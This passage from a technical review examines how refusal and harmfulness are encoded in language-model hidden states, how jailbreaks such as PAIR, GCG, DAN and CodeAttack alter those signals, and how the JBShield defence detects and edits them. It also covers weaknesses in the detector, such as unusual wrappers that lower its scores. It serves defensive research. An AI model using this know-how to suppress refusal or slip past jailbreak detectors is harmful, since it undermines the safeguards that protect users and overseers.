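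The comparison with refusal cones is not entirely fair because Winninger trained the cones on AdvBench and Alpaca prompts but fitted RFM-AGOP on matched pairs in four languages. Some of RFM-AGOP's advantage may come from the better data. The two automated judges also agreed only 84% of the time. But the clusters method improved with extra directions too, so the benefit of removing more than one doesn't depend on a single algorithm. Removing only the later directions was much less effective, which is consistent with one dominant direction and several weaker ones.

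### Concepts that no straight line separates

A concept might also be non-linear. Suppose harmful prompts have hidden states (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and harmless ones have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both sets average (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero, and no straight line separates them. But multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every harmful prompt and −1 for every harmless one. A later layer could compute something similar even though a linear method would find no direction to edit.

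There is some evidence that real models encode harmfulness non-linearly. Winninger's linear probes on Qwen's hidden states quickly passed 95% accuracy on a mostly English set of prompts about a few topics, but did much worse on a more varied multilingual set. They also did worse than Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. However, this gap might exist because Qwen's hidden states contain less information about harmfulness than Llama Guard's, not because the information is non-linear.

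In *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim, presenting a theorem that a non-linear concept cannot be perfectly erased without losing everything else. They start from an earlier result about linear erasure, which concerns edits of the form r(h) = Ph + b. Such an edit removes everything a linear classifier could use to predict the label Z if and only if the covariance between r(h) and Z is zero. Yang and colleagues describe this as making r(h) independent of Z, but zero covariance does not imply independence. In the four-point example, the covariance is already zero, yet the label is easy to recover.

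Their own theorem allows r to be any function. It assumes that the hidden states have finite variance, that Z is categorical and related to h, and that r(h) is statistically independent of Z. It measures the damage done by the edit as

J(r) = average of ‖r(h) − h‖²

with an optional weighting of the different directions. The theorem states that every such edit, unless it gives the same output for all prompts, does more damage than replacing every hidden state with the overall average. Erasing the concept perfectly would then be worse than erasing everything.

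As printed, the theorem is false. Let h = (Z, B), where Z is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, each half the time, and B is a fair coin flip (0 or 1) unrelated to harm. The edit r(h) = (0.5, B) removes all trace of Z and keeps B. Its damage is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for replacing both numbers with their averages. The proof wrongly treats r(h) as constant once Z is known. Independence only means that knowing Z doesn't change the probabilities of r(h)'s values, so r(h) can still vary with B.

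Even a correct theorem of this kind would rule out only perfect edits, which leave nothing for any classifier to find. A defence can be useful if it makes the model refuse more harmful requests with tolerable side effects. Perfect erasure isn't desirable for this purpose, because a model with no information about whether a request is harmful has no basis for refusing it. The counterexample doesn't address a more modest worry. If the same feature carries both harmful and useful content, removing it will do some damage, and the amount has to be measured.

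### Training the concept to be linear

Yang and colleagues' remedy, COCA (concept concentration), changes the training data. They had GPT-4o rewrite the example answers so that the model first lists the concepts in a request, then checks whether any are unsafe, and only then answers or refuses. Having to name the harm is meant to push the model towards a simpler, more linear representation of it.

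Yang and colleagues trained small edits to the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 harmful and 60,000 helpful examples. The average attack success rate over six types of jailbreak fell from 44.9% with ordinary answers to 10.4% with rewritten ones using one editing method, LoFiT, and from 44.3% to 22.4% using another, ReFT. Average scores on maths and coding changed by less than one percentage point. When they replaced the specific concepts with one generic phrase, attacks succeeded more often.

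Those starting figures come from a base model without Meta's safety training, so the improvement looks larger than it would on a finished chat model. Meta's chat version resisted three of the six attacks slightly better than the COCA model did. COCA's main advantage was against requests disguised as code, which succeeded 36.0% of the time against the COCA model and 68.5% against Meta's chat version.

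It is also uncertain whether COCA works by making the concept linear. In two-dimensional plots of the hidden states, harmful and helpful prompts separate more clearly after the training. But the model also learns to write out a safety check before it answers, which could reduce jailbreaks even if the concept is not linear. Yang and colleagues give a derivation in which the covariance between the hidden states and the harm label is parallel to the weights of a concept classifier. For a yes-or-no label, though, this covariance is a multiple of the difference between the two classes' mean hidden states, so the derivation shows at most that the classifier's weights point in the same direction as that difference. Non-linear information about harm could remain elsewhere in the hidden states.

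### Does safety share directions with general ability?

Even if a concept is linear, it may be impossible to edit without affecting ordinary tasks that rely on the same directions. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a subspace specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models. Most of their experiments concern weights. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and took the largest singular directions of the difference as the candidate subspace.

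They then trained the models further on either maths problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the weight change inside the candidate subspace. Keeping this part made the maths training more useful and the harmful training more harmful than keeping the part inside a random subspace. In another test, they trained on a mixture that was 20% harmful and deleted the part of the change inside the candidate subspace. Harmfulness and maths ability both fell, so the subspace seems to contain directions to which the model is sensitive in general.

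This is a serious problem for defences that try to protect a safety subspace during further training, but it has less bearing on edits to hidden states while a model runs. Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and helpful prompts occupy overlapping subspaces of the hidden states, but two sets of points can span the same plane and still lie on opposite sides of a line in that plane. Arditi and colleagues' results need only that kind of separation.

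Yang and colleagues' tests show more clearly that edits at run time can damage a model's abilities. They applied affine concept editing, which combines removing a direction with adding one, to Llama 3.1 8B. The average attack success rate was only 9.3%, but the average score on maths and coding was 7.3%, compared with about 44% for the other methods. A gentler setting might have preserved more ability.

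### Repetitive refusals in the training data

The shape of a refusal subspace may depend on how the developer wrote the training examples. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) studied this in OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Safety training often uses refusals with the same opening, such as "I'm sorry". To make a given first token more likely, training moves the last layer's hidden state towards that token's stored vector and away from the model's current predictions. If every refusal starts with the same token, part of this movement is the same for every harmful prompt, whatever its topic.

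Labunets measures the effect with the stable rank of a matrix:

stable rank = (sum of the squared singular values) / (largest squared singular value)

Stable rank is 1 if all the rows of a matrix are parallel, and it rises as they spread over more directions. For a matrix that records only the first token of each refusal, it equals 1 divided by the frequency of the most common first token. It is therefore 1 if every refusal starts with the same token, and 8 if the refusals are split equally among eight first tokens. Labunets subtracted the average hidden state for harmless prompts from the hidden states for 60 harmful prompts and found stable ranks of about 1 to 3.

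To test the cause, Labunets trained the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, with refusals that began in between 1 and 16 different ways, and compared the versions when each first refused at least 60% of the questions. More varied openings gave a higher stable rank, and removing the difference in means reduced refusal less. Since the questions stayed the same, this is fairly direct evidence that repetitive refusals help create a narrow refusal subspace.

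This evidence comes from only one very small model, and Labunets computed each direction from the same prompts used to test its removal. The study did not try removing several directions, and doing so might undo the extra protection. Stable rank gives most weight to large differences between hidden states, so a low value doesn't rule out directions along which the differences are small but have important effects. The mechanism concerns how the model begins a refusal, so the representation of harm itself could have a different shape.

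### What this means for editing a single vector

If one direction is enough, an operator can add it whenever the model should refuse, and the main choice is how strongly to add it. Joad and colleagues' results suggest that changing the direction makes little difference to the balance between protection and over-refusal. However, Wollschläger and colleagues got a better balance with their trained direction than with the difference in means. A better vector may therefore help somewhat, but choosing which prompts to edit would probably help more.

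If a concept has several directions, adding one of them may still work, because the operator needs only one reliable way to trigger refusal. Detection and removal are harder, because a monitor that tracks one direction could miss a jailbreak that acts on another, and deleting one direction could leave much of a jailbreak's effect in place. The experiments on models of about 7 to 14 billion parameters fit this view best. In them, adding a direction has almost the effect we would expect if refusal were one-dimensional, but removing one often does not.

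If the concept is non-linear, adding the same vector can help with one harmful prompt and hurt with another. In the four-point example, adding (1, 1) moves the harmful prompt at (1, 1) to (2, 2), where the harm signal is stronger, and the one at (−1, −1) to (0, 0), where the signal disappears. The operator would need an edit that changes with the prompt, or a model trained to represent the concept more simply. If the model also uses the direction for ordinary tasks, even an edit that targets the concept correctly will make the model somewhat worse at those tasks.

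## What does a jailbreak change in the hidden states?

A successful jailbreak asks for the same thing as a plain harmful request, but the model answers it instead of refusing. Researchers disagree about what changes in the hidden states. The jailbreak might cause the model to represent the request as harmless. Or the model might still represent the request as harmful, while the jailbreak suppresses refusal or adds something else that outweighs the harm. The right edit depends on which explanation is correct.

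### A second concept alongside the harm

Zhang and colleagues designed JBShield on the view that the model still registers harm in a jailbreak, and that the jailbreak adds a second concept that favours compliance. To find this jailbreak direction, they paired jailbreaks with plain harmful requests, took the top singular vector of the differences, and translated it into words through the model's vocabulary. At layer 24 of Mistral 7B, the top words were:

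| Attack | Top words for the jailbreak direction |
|---|---|
| PAIR | yes, sure, Sure, Subject |
| DrAttack | sure, Sure, response, Response |
| SAA | sure, Sure, mystery, CHANT |
| Hand-written prompts | understood, Hello, received, interpreted |
| AutoDAN | character, protagon, persona, imagined |
| Base64 | decode, interpretation, received, reception |
| Zulu | CHANT, translate, IMIT, translated |
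| GCG | CHANT, Subject, plaat, bekan |
| Puzzler | bekan, occas, CHANT, plaat |

PAIR, DrAttack and SAA fit the theory well. The words for AutoDAN, Base64 and Zulu describe the disguise and have little to do with compliance. The lists for GCG and Puzzler are mostly unreadable, although Zhang and colleagues say GCG strengthens compliance. GCG gives "sure" and "start" in Vicuna 7B, but in Llama 2 7B it gives "press", "in", "gon" and "Krie".

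The evidence that the model still detects harm is also mixed. When jailbreaks were compared with harmless prompts in Mistral, the word list for GCG contained warning words but the one for Puzzler didn't, and the one for hand-written prompts contained "understood", "received" and "hell". Even plain harmful requests don't always produce words about harm. In Llama 2 7B, their top words were "Sorry", "cannot", "I" and "sorry", which look more like the start of a refusal.

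These word lists can't show how strong a concept is, because the direction is a unit vector. A jailbreak that removed most of the harm signal could produce the same words as one that removed none, as long as the remaining signal was still the largest difference from harmless prompts. The attacks in JBShield's tests succeeded 61% of the time on average without a defence, so some of the warning words may also come from jailbreaks the model refused.

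A jailbreak direction includes both what the jailbreak added and what it removed, so the direction alone doesn't show that the jailbreak added anything. Suppose a plain harmful request has 8 units of refusal and 0 of role-play, and its jailbroken version has 2 and 5. The difference is (−6, 5). Subtracting it from the jailbroken version removes the role-play and adds 6 units of refusal, which restores (8, 0). Similarly, "sure" could top the list of words associated with the direction because the jailbreak made the model more willing or because it removed "sorry".

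### Does the harm signal fall?

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) measured the strength of the harm signal in four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They had ChatGPT rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with most of the same words, and computed the difference between the mean hidden states for the two sets of requests at a middle layer of each model. They then measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the hidden state at the end of successful jailbreak prompts.

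In most of the models, requests had much lower similarity with a jailbreak than without one. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. However, a larger drop didn't reliably mean a more successful attack. Two of the jailbreaks with the largest drops put the harmful request among unrelated writing tasks or poems. In Vicuna 13B, these succeeded 79% and 33% of the time, while AIM, a role-play jailbreak, succeeded 97% of the time. In Qwen 1.5 14B, a jailbreak that casts the model as an "evil confidant" had a fairly small drop but succeeded 97% of the time.

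Ball and colleagues call their evidence correlational and suggest that lowering the harm signal may not be the only way to jailbreak a model. They averaged over successful jailbreaks only, so failed attempts of the same type might show the same drop in the signal, which limits what the drop can explain.

This result and JBShield's can both be true because they use different baselines. JBShield compares jailbreaks with harmless prompts, while Ball and colleagues compare them with plain harmful prompts. If harmless prompts scored 0 for harm, jailbreaks 6 and plain harmful prompts 10, the model would still detect harm in the jailbreaks, but less than in the plain harmful prompts.

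### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Both studies read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, after the template tokens. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues argue that this position mostly encodes refusal. They compared it with the last token of the user's instruction in the chat models Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B.

Most harmful prompts draw refusals and most harmless ones don't, so ordinary examples can't separate the two concepts. Zhao and colleagues used the exceptions, which are harmful prompts that the model answers and harmless prompts that it refuses. For each hidden state h, they computed

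s = cos(h, average for refused harmful prompts) − cos(h, average for answered harmless prompts)

A positive s means h is closer to the refused harmful prompts. At the last token of the instruction, harmful prompts mostly scored above zero even when the model answered them, and harmless prompts mostly scored below zero even when the model refused. At the last template token, the pattern reversed, and the score tracked whether the model refused. The reversal appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen 2, but only in later layers in Llama 2.

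The template tokens also affect whether a model refuses harmful requests. When Zhao and colleagues left them out, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 85% in Llama 2, from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen 2.

They then computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the template. In Llama 2, their average cosine similarity was only about 0.1. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time at its best layer and the refusal direction 100% of the time. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction was much less effective.

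Since both directions can cause refusal, Zhao and colleagues needed a test in which they would have opposite effects. They embedded a request in a question that asked whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that judges the request to be harmful should now give the affirmative answer. In Qwen 2, the results were as follows:

- With harmless requests, the unedited model tended to answer "No". Adding the harmfulness direction moved its answers towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No".
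- With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction moved the answers to "No". Subtracting the refusal direction did not.

Other models and other wordings of the question gave similar results. The harmfulness direction also makes the model refuse ordinary requests, so it does not simply make the model say yes. The refusal direction pushes towards a negative reply both to the question and to ordinary requests, so Zhao and colleagues think it represents the form of a refusal more than a judgement about harm.

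The table shows the share of successful jailbreaks that still scored as harmful at the end of the instruction, with scores averaged over all layers.

| Model | Optimised suffix (GCG) | Persuasive rewriting | Jailbreak template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 42% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91% | 65% | 100% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 100% | 75% | 54% |

In these figures, suffixes almost always leave the harm signal in place, persuasion often removes it, and the effect of templates varies by model. The score isn't high for every prompt, since 79% to 100% of wrongly refused harmless prompts scored as harmless, but those prompts had no suffix or template attached. A strange template might raise the score even when the request inside it is harmless, so some of the 100% figures could overstate how well the models detect the harm itself.

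### Different attacks lower different signals

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. In the Llama model, the two directions are most similar around layer 12 and furthest apart between about layers 20 and 28, so an input can more easily activate one without the other in these late layers.

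At layer 27, three attacks had different effects. DAN, a hand-written persona prompt, left the harmfulness signal high but lowered refusal. PAIR's rewritten requests pushed harmfulness below zero but left the refusal direction active. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task, lowered both, so its prompts looked much like harmless ones.

The DAN result matches what Zhao and colleagues found for templates in the Llama models, and PAIR's low harmfulness matches their result for persuasion. But PAIR apparently succeeded while the refusal signal was still active, which conflicts with Chua and colleagues' conclusion that successful attacks suppress refusal while the model reads the prompt. Perhaps the refusal direction at layer 27 no longer controls the answer, since only a few layers remain after it.

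Chua and colleagues also averaged hidden states over the first 32 tokens of each response and computed two more directions. The response harmfulness direction runs from harmless answers to harmful ones, and the response refusal direction runs from harmful answers to refusals of the same requests. They obtained the harmful answers by removing the refusal direction from the model. DAN and PAIR responses scored high on both directions, and CodeAttack responses scored moderately. Chua and colleagues take this as evidence that the model detects harmful content while writing it, even if it did not detect the harm in the prompt.

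The harmfulness direction may partly reflect topic, because the harmful and harmless answers come from different requests. A model writing about weapons will have hidden states that represent weapons, whether or not they also mark the text as unacceptable. The high refusal scores are even more surprising, because the responses are compliant and the refusal direction points away from compliant answers. The plot uses the token where each kind of attack scores highest, which may exaggerate signals that are weak in most of the response.

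The pattern is less clear in other models. In Qwen 2.5, the two prompt directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.05 to 0.17 across most layers, with no peak like the one in Llama. Yet Chua and colleagues, comparing five model families, list Qwen and Mistral as having the most entangled prompt directions. They also describe CodeAttack inconsistently, reporting moderate refusal scores for its responses at layer 27 of Llama in one place and negative scores from layer 24 onwards in another. The late-layer gap is therefore best treated as a finding about Llama 3.1 8B.

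### Low layers or late layers?

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, place the main change in much earlier layers. They reviewed studies that had attributed jailbreaks to low, middle or deep layers, and suspected the disagreement came from small samples, typically about 100 prompts. When they enlarged the sample for one of these studies, about half of the jailbreaks resembled harmful prompts, whereas most in the original sample had resembled harmless ones.

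Gao and colleagues used 32,507 prompts and seven attacks on Vicuna 7B. They took the last token's hidden state at each layer and plotted it in two dimensions with multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve the distances between points. Harmful prompts formed a cluster. Jailbreaks moved outside it from the low layers onwards, and the shift was strongest in the low and middle layers. Harmful and harmless prompts overlapped in most layers, so they reject the idea that a jailbreak crosses a straight line from the harmful side to the harmless side. They propose that a jailbreak moves the hidden state out of a closed region in which the model is sensitive to harm. They call this region the safety boundary.

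To test this idea, Gao and colleagues moved the hidden states of harmful prompts by a distance r in a random direction. With r = 0, the model resisted more than 99% of the prompts. Resistance fell as r increased, especially sharply between 10 and 20 at the lowest layer. They define the most vulnerable distance as the r at which resistance falls fastest, and use it to estimate the size of the safety boundary. This distance increased with depth, so they interpret the boundary as smallest in the low layers.

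The large sample is an improvement, but the evidence doesn't fully support the conclusions. Points that overlap in a flat plot may still be separable in the full 4,096-dimensional space. Ball and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests were linearly separable in Vicuna 13B, though their matched pairs may have made separation easier. A shift of 15 in a random direction also typically adds only about 0.23 units (15/√4,096) along any given direction. The test therefore shows that a large disturbance weakens refusal, but jailbreaks may work differently. Hidden states also usually grow longer with depth, so the same shift disturbs later layers proportionally less, which alone could make the boundary seem to expand.

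The early shift is probably real, but it may not cause the model to comply. A gibberish suffix or a picture made of text characters changes the surface of the prompt, and low layers mainly represent surface features. The shift could begin in those layers as a difference in text and affect refusal only in higher layers.

### Goal and framing

Another way to divide a jailbreak is into what it asks for and how it asks. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, call these the goal and the framing. They borrow a model from research on how people respond to differently worded choices. In this model, completing a task has several rewards r and penalties b, and the framing sets the weight w of each consideration. The language model complies if

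w·(r − b) > U

where U is a threshold it has learned.

For example, suppose a request scores +3 for usefulness and −5 for danger, and U is 0. With equal weights of 0.5, the total is −1 and the model refuses. If a film-script framing changes the weights to 0.8 and 0.2, the total is 1.4 and the model complies. The danger score is still −5 but counts for less, which would explain how a jailbreak could work without hiding the harm. The equation is an assumption, though, and Farzam and colleagues didn't measure these weights inside a language model.

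Researchers have tried to separate a prompt's goal from its framing in hidden states. They built a set of 6,269 prompts in which GPT-4.1 varied one and kept the other fixed. They then trained a small network to turn each hidden state into a goal vector and a framing vector, so that prompts with the same goal had similar goal vectors and prompts with the same framing had similar framing vectors.

The separation between goal and framing was only partial. In Llama 3 8B, the goal explained 37% of the variance in the goal vectors and the framing explained 18%. In the framing vectors, the framing explained 22% and the goal explained 18%. The framing vectors were still useful for detecting jailbreaks. Farzam and colleagues flagged prompts whose framing was unusual compared with that of about 1,200 harmless prompts. Using a selected layer, their detector was 74% to 94% accurate across eight models.

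They also found that the goal and framing signals are strongest at different layers. They examined only the second half of each model, so their results can't confirm or refute Gao and colleagues' claim about low layers. The network was also harder to train at some layers than others, so a weak signal at one layer may partly reflect poor training there.

### How far the measurements explain the disagreement

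| Study | Where it reads the hidden states | Reported effect of a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Last token, one layer per model | Harm remains and a second concept appears |
| Ball and colleagues | End-of-instruction tag, middle layer | Harm usually falls |
| *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* | Last instruction token and last template token, all layers | Refusal falls, and persuasion often lowers harm too |
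| Chua and colleagues | The same two tokens and the response, mainly layer 27 | Harm, refusal or both fall, depending on the attack |
| Gao and colleagues | Last token, all layers | The hidden state leaves the harmful region early |

The choice of token explains much of the difference between these results. Ball and colleagues' harmfulness direction comes from a template token, so Zhao and colleagues would say that it mostly measures refusal. If so, Ball and colleagues found that jailbreaks lower refusal, which is less surprising and fits the other studies. Ball and colleagues knew of this problem and tried a second direction averaged over all the tokens of the instruction. The drops were smaller in three of the four models but didn't disappear.

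JBShield's word lists also make more sense if the last token mainly encodes refusal. In Mistral, the lists for PAIR prompts still included "caution" and "warning", while those for hand-written prompts did not. Chua and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3.1, where PAIR left the refusal direction active and the hand-written DAN prompt suppressed it. The match isn't perfect, because the lists for hand-written prompts in Llama 3 8B included "Illegal" and "unethical".

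The choice of layer also matters. In a model like Llama 3.1 8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions nearly coincide in the middle layers, so measurements there may not distinguish a drop in harmfulness from a drop in refusal. Some disagreements seem to reflect real differences between models, such as the small drop in MPT 7B and the late appearance of refusal in Llama 2.

Differences in token, layer or model do not explain why PAIR attacks succeed even when the refusal signal is active. Researchers would need to run the same prompts through the same models to tell whether the early shift seen in Vicuna leads to the late separation seen in Llama.

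### Which edit each account implies

If a jailbreak weakens the harm signal in the hidden states, the natural edit is to add the harmfulness direction. This suits persuasion attacks and PAIR. It is less promising for DAN, where the harm signal is already high but doesn't lead to refusal. How well the edit works also depends on the model, since adding the harmfulness direction in Llama 2 and Qwen 2 produced far fewer refusals than adding the refusal direction.

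Adding the refusal direction avoids this dependence because it can make a model refuse whether or not the model represents the request as harmful. The operator therefore has to choose carefully when to add it. JBShield adds a vector that Zhang and colleagues call the toxic concept and compute at the last token. If Zhao and colleagues are right about that token, JBShield is mostly adding refusal.

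If a jailbreak introduces a second concept, subtracting the jailbreak direction might stop it, and JBShield also does this. Ball and colleagues found causal evidence that such directions matter. Adding them to the hidden states for plain harmful requests made Vicuna 13B give harmful answers 34% to 83% of the time, compared with 3% for a random vector. Subtracting them from jailbreaks that had worked, including types other than the one a direction came from, cut average success from 100% to at most 14%. Random vectors cut it to between 57% and 71%, so some of the effect comes simply from disturbing the hidden states. These tests don't show whether subtraction works by removing a new concept or by restoring refusal, as in the role-play example.

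An operator could try a similar edit that weakens the framing and leaves the goal alone. Farzam and colleagues built only a detector, so this edit is untested. It might also interfere with legitimate requests, which can share a framing with harmful ones. Their dataset uses a film consultant as the framing for both cheating in online exams and protecting creative work from piracy.

Gao and colleagues' account is a reason to keep the hidden state within its usual range, which their defence does by compressing unusually large values. The defence doesn't need a direction for harm or refusal, but it assumes that jailbreaks produce unusual values, and an attack written in ordinary prose may not produce them.

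Chua and colleagues instead train the model so that its harmfulness and refusal signals rise together. Their results suggest that CodeAttack would be the hardest jailbreak for most of these edits to stop, because it leaves both signals close to those of a harmless request. An operator could still add the refusal signal to a CodeAttack prompt, but couldn't tell from either signal that the prompt needed it.

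## How does a complete defence work, from calibration to edited output?

JBShield adds the harmfulness direction to the model's hidden states and subtracts the jailbreak direction, but only when a detector has classified the prompt as a jailbreak. The operator computes everything the defence needs from 90 example prompts and doesn't have to train the model.

### What the operator computes in advance

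In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the calibration set has 90 prompts. Of these, 30 are harmless instructions from Alpaca, 30 are plainly harmful requests from AdvBench and a similar collection called HEx-PHI, and 30 are jailbreaks from a single attack, such as GCG. The operator runs the model on all 90 prompts and records the last token's hidden state at every layer.

The operator then makes two comparisons, each of which gives a layer, a direction, a reference point, a threshold and a strength.

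| | Harmfulness | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts compared | Harmful with harmless | Jailbreak with harmful |
| Direction | v_t | v_j |
| Reference point | Average harmless hidden state | Average harmful hidden state |
| Threshold for detection | T_t | T_j |
| Strength of the edit | a_t | a_j |

For each comparison, the operator picks the layer where the hidden states of the two kinds of prompt have the lowest average cosine similarity, so the harmfulness layer and the jailbreak layer can differ. The direction is the top singular vector of the differences between the hidden states of randomly paired prompts at that layer.

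### Scoring a new prompt

When a new prompt arrives, the detector takes its hidden state h at the harmfulness layer and subtracts the average harmless hidden state m:

d = h − m

Zhang and colleagues then apply singular value decomposition to a matrix whose only row is d. This is simpler than it sounds. The top singular vector is the unit vector v that maximises (d·v)². If θ is the angle between d and v, then d·v = ‖d‖ cos θ, which is largest when v points the same way as d. For a single prompt, the decomposition therefore just divides d by its own length. The harmfulness score is the cosine similarity between the result and v_t:

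s_t = (d·v_t) / ‖d‖

The jailbreak score s_j has the same form, but uses the jailbreak layer, the average harmful hidden state and v_j.

A singular vector can have either sign, so a programmer has to make sure that v_t points towards the harmful prompts and that d points away from the reference point. A flipped sign would turn a score of 0.9 into −0.9.

Dividing by the length of d also makes the score measure how much of the prompt's difference from an average harmless prompt lies along v_t, rather than how much harm signal the prompt contains. Suppose d has 5 units along v_t and 12 units perpendicular to it. Its length is 13, so the score is 5/13, or about 0.38. A prompt with only 0.05 units along v_t and nothing else would score 1. Real prompts are rarely that close to the average, but a long, unusual wrapper could lower a harmful request's score without removing any harm signal.

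Even so, the score works much better than comparing each prompt's hidden state directly with the average harmless and harmful ones, without subtracting a reference point. When Zhang and colleagues tried this simpler method, it had an average F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.94 for JBShield. A likely reason is that hidden states have a lot in common whatever the prompt, and subtracting the reference point removes most of what they share.

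### Setting the thresholds

The operator scores the calibration prompts in the same way and chooses the threshold T that maximises Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing. For the harmfulness score, it is

J = (share of harmful prompts scoring at least T) − (share of harmless prompts scoring at least T)

Suppose five harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless ones score 0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0 and −0.2. With T = 0.6, the detector catches four of the harmful prompts and flags none of the harmless ones, so J is 0.8. Lowering T to 0.3 catches the last harmful prompt but also flags two harmless ones, and J falls to 0.6, so the operator would choose T = 0.6. The operator sets the jailbreak threshold with the same calculation, using jailbreaks and plain harmful requests.

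Youden's J gives equal weight to missing 1% of jailbreaks and flagging 1% of harmless prompts, but most services receive far more harmless prompts than jailbreaks. If one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, a detector that catches 95% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless prompts would raise 95 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones per 100,000 prompts. An operator might therefore want a higher threshold than the one that maximises J.

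JBShield classifies a prompt as a jailbreak only if it meets both the harmfulness threshold (s_t ≥ T_t) and the jailbreak threshold (s_j ≥ T_j). A plain harmful request should meet only the harmfulness threshold, in which case JBShield leaves it to the model's own safety training. A harmless role-play request should meet only the jailbreak threshold, and the model should answer it as usual.

### The edit

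If a prompt passes both tests, JBShield makes these changes:

at the harmfulness layer: h' = h + a_t·v_t

at the jailbreak layer: h' = h − a_j·v_j

The changes apply to the hidden states of all the tokens, not just the last one. Each strength is a difference between two averages from the calibration set:

a_t = (average of h·v_t for harmful prompts) − (average of h·v_t for harmless prompts)

a_j = (average of h·v_j for jailbreaks) − (average of h·v_j for harmful prompts)

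The average of the dot products equals the dot product of the average, so a_t = (μ₊ − μ₋)·v_t, where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average harmful and harmless hidden states. JBShield therefore adds the part of the difference in means, μ₊ − μ₋, that lies along v_t. If v_t points in the same direction as this difference, JBShield adds all of it, as Arditi and colleagues did to make models refuse.

### One prompt from start to finish

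This example uses a made-up model in which each hidden state consists of two numbers. The table below lists the values the operator has after calibration, and its last row gives the hidden states from a jailbreak that arrives afterwards.

| | Harmfulness layer | Jailbreak layer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference point | Harmless average, (1, 1) | Harmful average, (2, 1) |
| Average for the other class | Harmful, (4, 5) | Jailbreak, (4, −0.5) |
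| Direction | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Threshold | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Strength | 5 | 2.5 |
| New prompt's hidden state | (5, 4) | (5, 1) |

At the harmfulness layer, the prompt differs from the reference point by (4, 3). Dividing by the length, 5, gives (0.8, 0.6). The score is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, above the threshold. At the jailbreak layer, the difference is (3, 0), which becomes (1, 0) after dividing by its length, and the score is 0.8. Both scores exceed their thresholds, so JBShield edits the prompt's hidden states.

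The addition turns (5, 4) into (8, 8). The component along v_t rises from 6.2 to 11.2, well above the average of 6.4 for plain harmful requests. This happens because the jailbreak had kept nearly all of its harm signal and JBShield added a full dose anyway. The subtraction turns (5, 1) into (3, 2.5), and the component along v_j falls from 3.4 to 0.9, close to the average of 1.0 for plain harmful requests. (In a real model, whichever edit comes first would also affect the hidden state at the other layer.)

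Because the strengths are fixed, a stronger jailbreak with a component of 6 along v_j would still have 3.5 after the edit, as much as an average jailbreak has before it. Zhang and colleagues also consider the fixed strength a limitation, because the concepts become more or less active as the model writes its answer. They suggest adjusting the strength as the answer develops.

### How well the detector works

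Zhang and colleagues tested JBShield on Mistral 7B, Vicuna 7B and 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They used 32,600 jailbreak prompts from nine attacks, which covered all five families of jailbreak. The detector averaged 0.95 in accuracy and 0.94 in F1. Llama Guard, a safety classifier that Meta trained on about 14,000 examples, averaged 0.62 in accuracy and 0.75 in F1 on the same prompts, though it did better than JBShield on DrAttack prompts for Mistral.

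For at least some entries, the published "accuracy" seems to be recall. The test sets contained equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, so a detector that flagged nothing should have an accuracy of 0.50, but the published results give such detectors 0.00.

This matters for estimating false alarms. If r is recall and f is the share of harmless prompts that the detector flags, then with equal numbers of each

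F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f)

For hand-written jailbreaks on Mistral, the published accuracy is 0.84 and F1 is 0.86. The detector flagged about 11% of the harmless prompts if 0.84 is recall, or about 30% if it is accuracy in the usual sense. Either rate would be high for a public chatbot, since the harmless prompts were ordinary Alpaca instructions. This is one of the worst cases, and both scores are 0.97 or higher for many other combinations of model and jailbreak.

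JBShield looks better in a separate test on OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that seem harmful. Zhang and colleagues used a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts, and JBShield flagged 6% of them on Mistral, 4% on Vicuna 7B and none on the other three models. The result should depend on the attack used for calibration, which Zhang and colleagues don't name in their description of this test.

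Zhang and colleagues also collected 100 hand-written jailbreaks that worked on all five models, using 30 for calibration and 70 for testing. The detector's accuracy ranged from 0.79 on Vicuna 13B to 0.88 on Mistral, so it was somewhat less reliable on the prompts an operator would most want to catch.

The independent evidence is less favourable. Farzam and colleagues ran JBShield's detector on their own dataset of varied goals and framings. Across eight models, accuracy ranged from 0.59 to 0.75 and F1 from 0.62 to 0.76. They were comparing JBShield with their framing detector, which had an advantage because part of it was trained on that dataset. On PAIR prompts, they measured JBShield's accuracy at 0.77 to 0.91 on four models, similar to Zhang and colleagues' results, so the lower scores on their own dataset probably reflect its difficulty more than a mistake in running JBShield.

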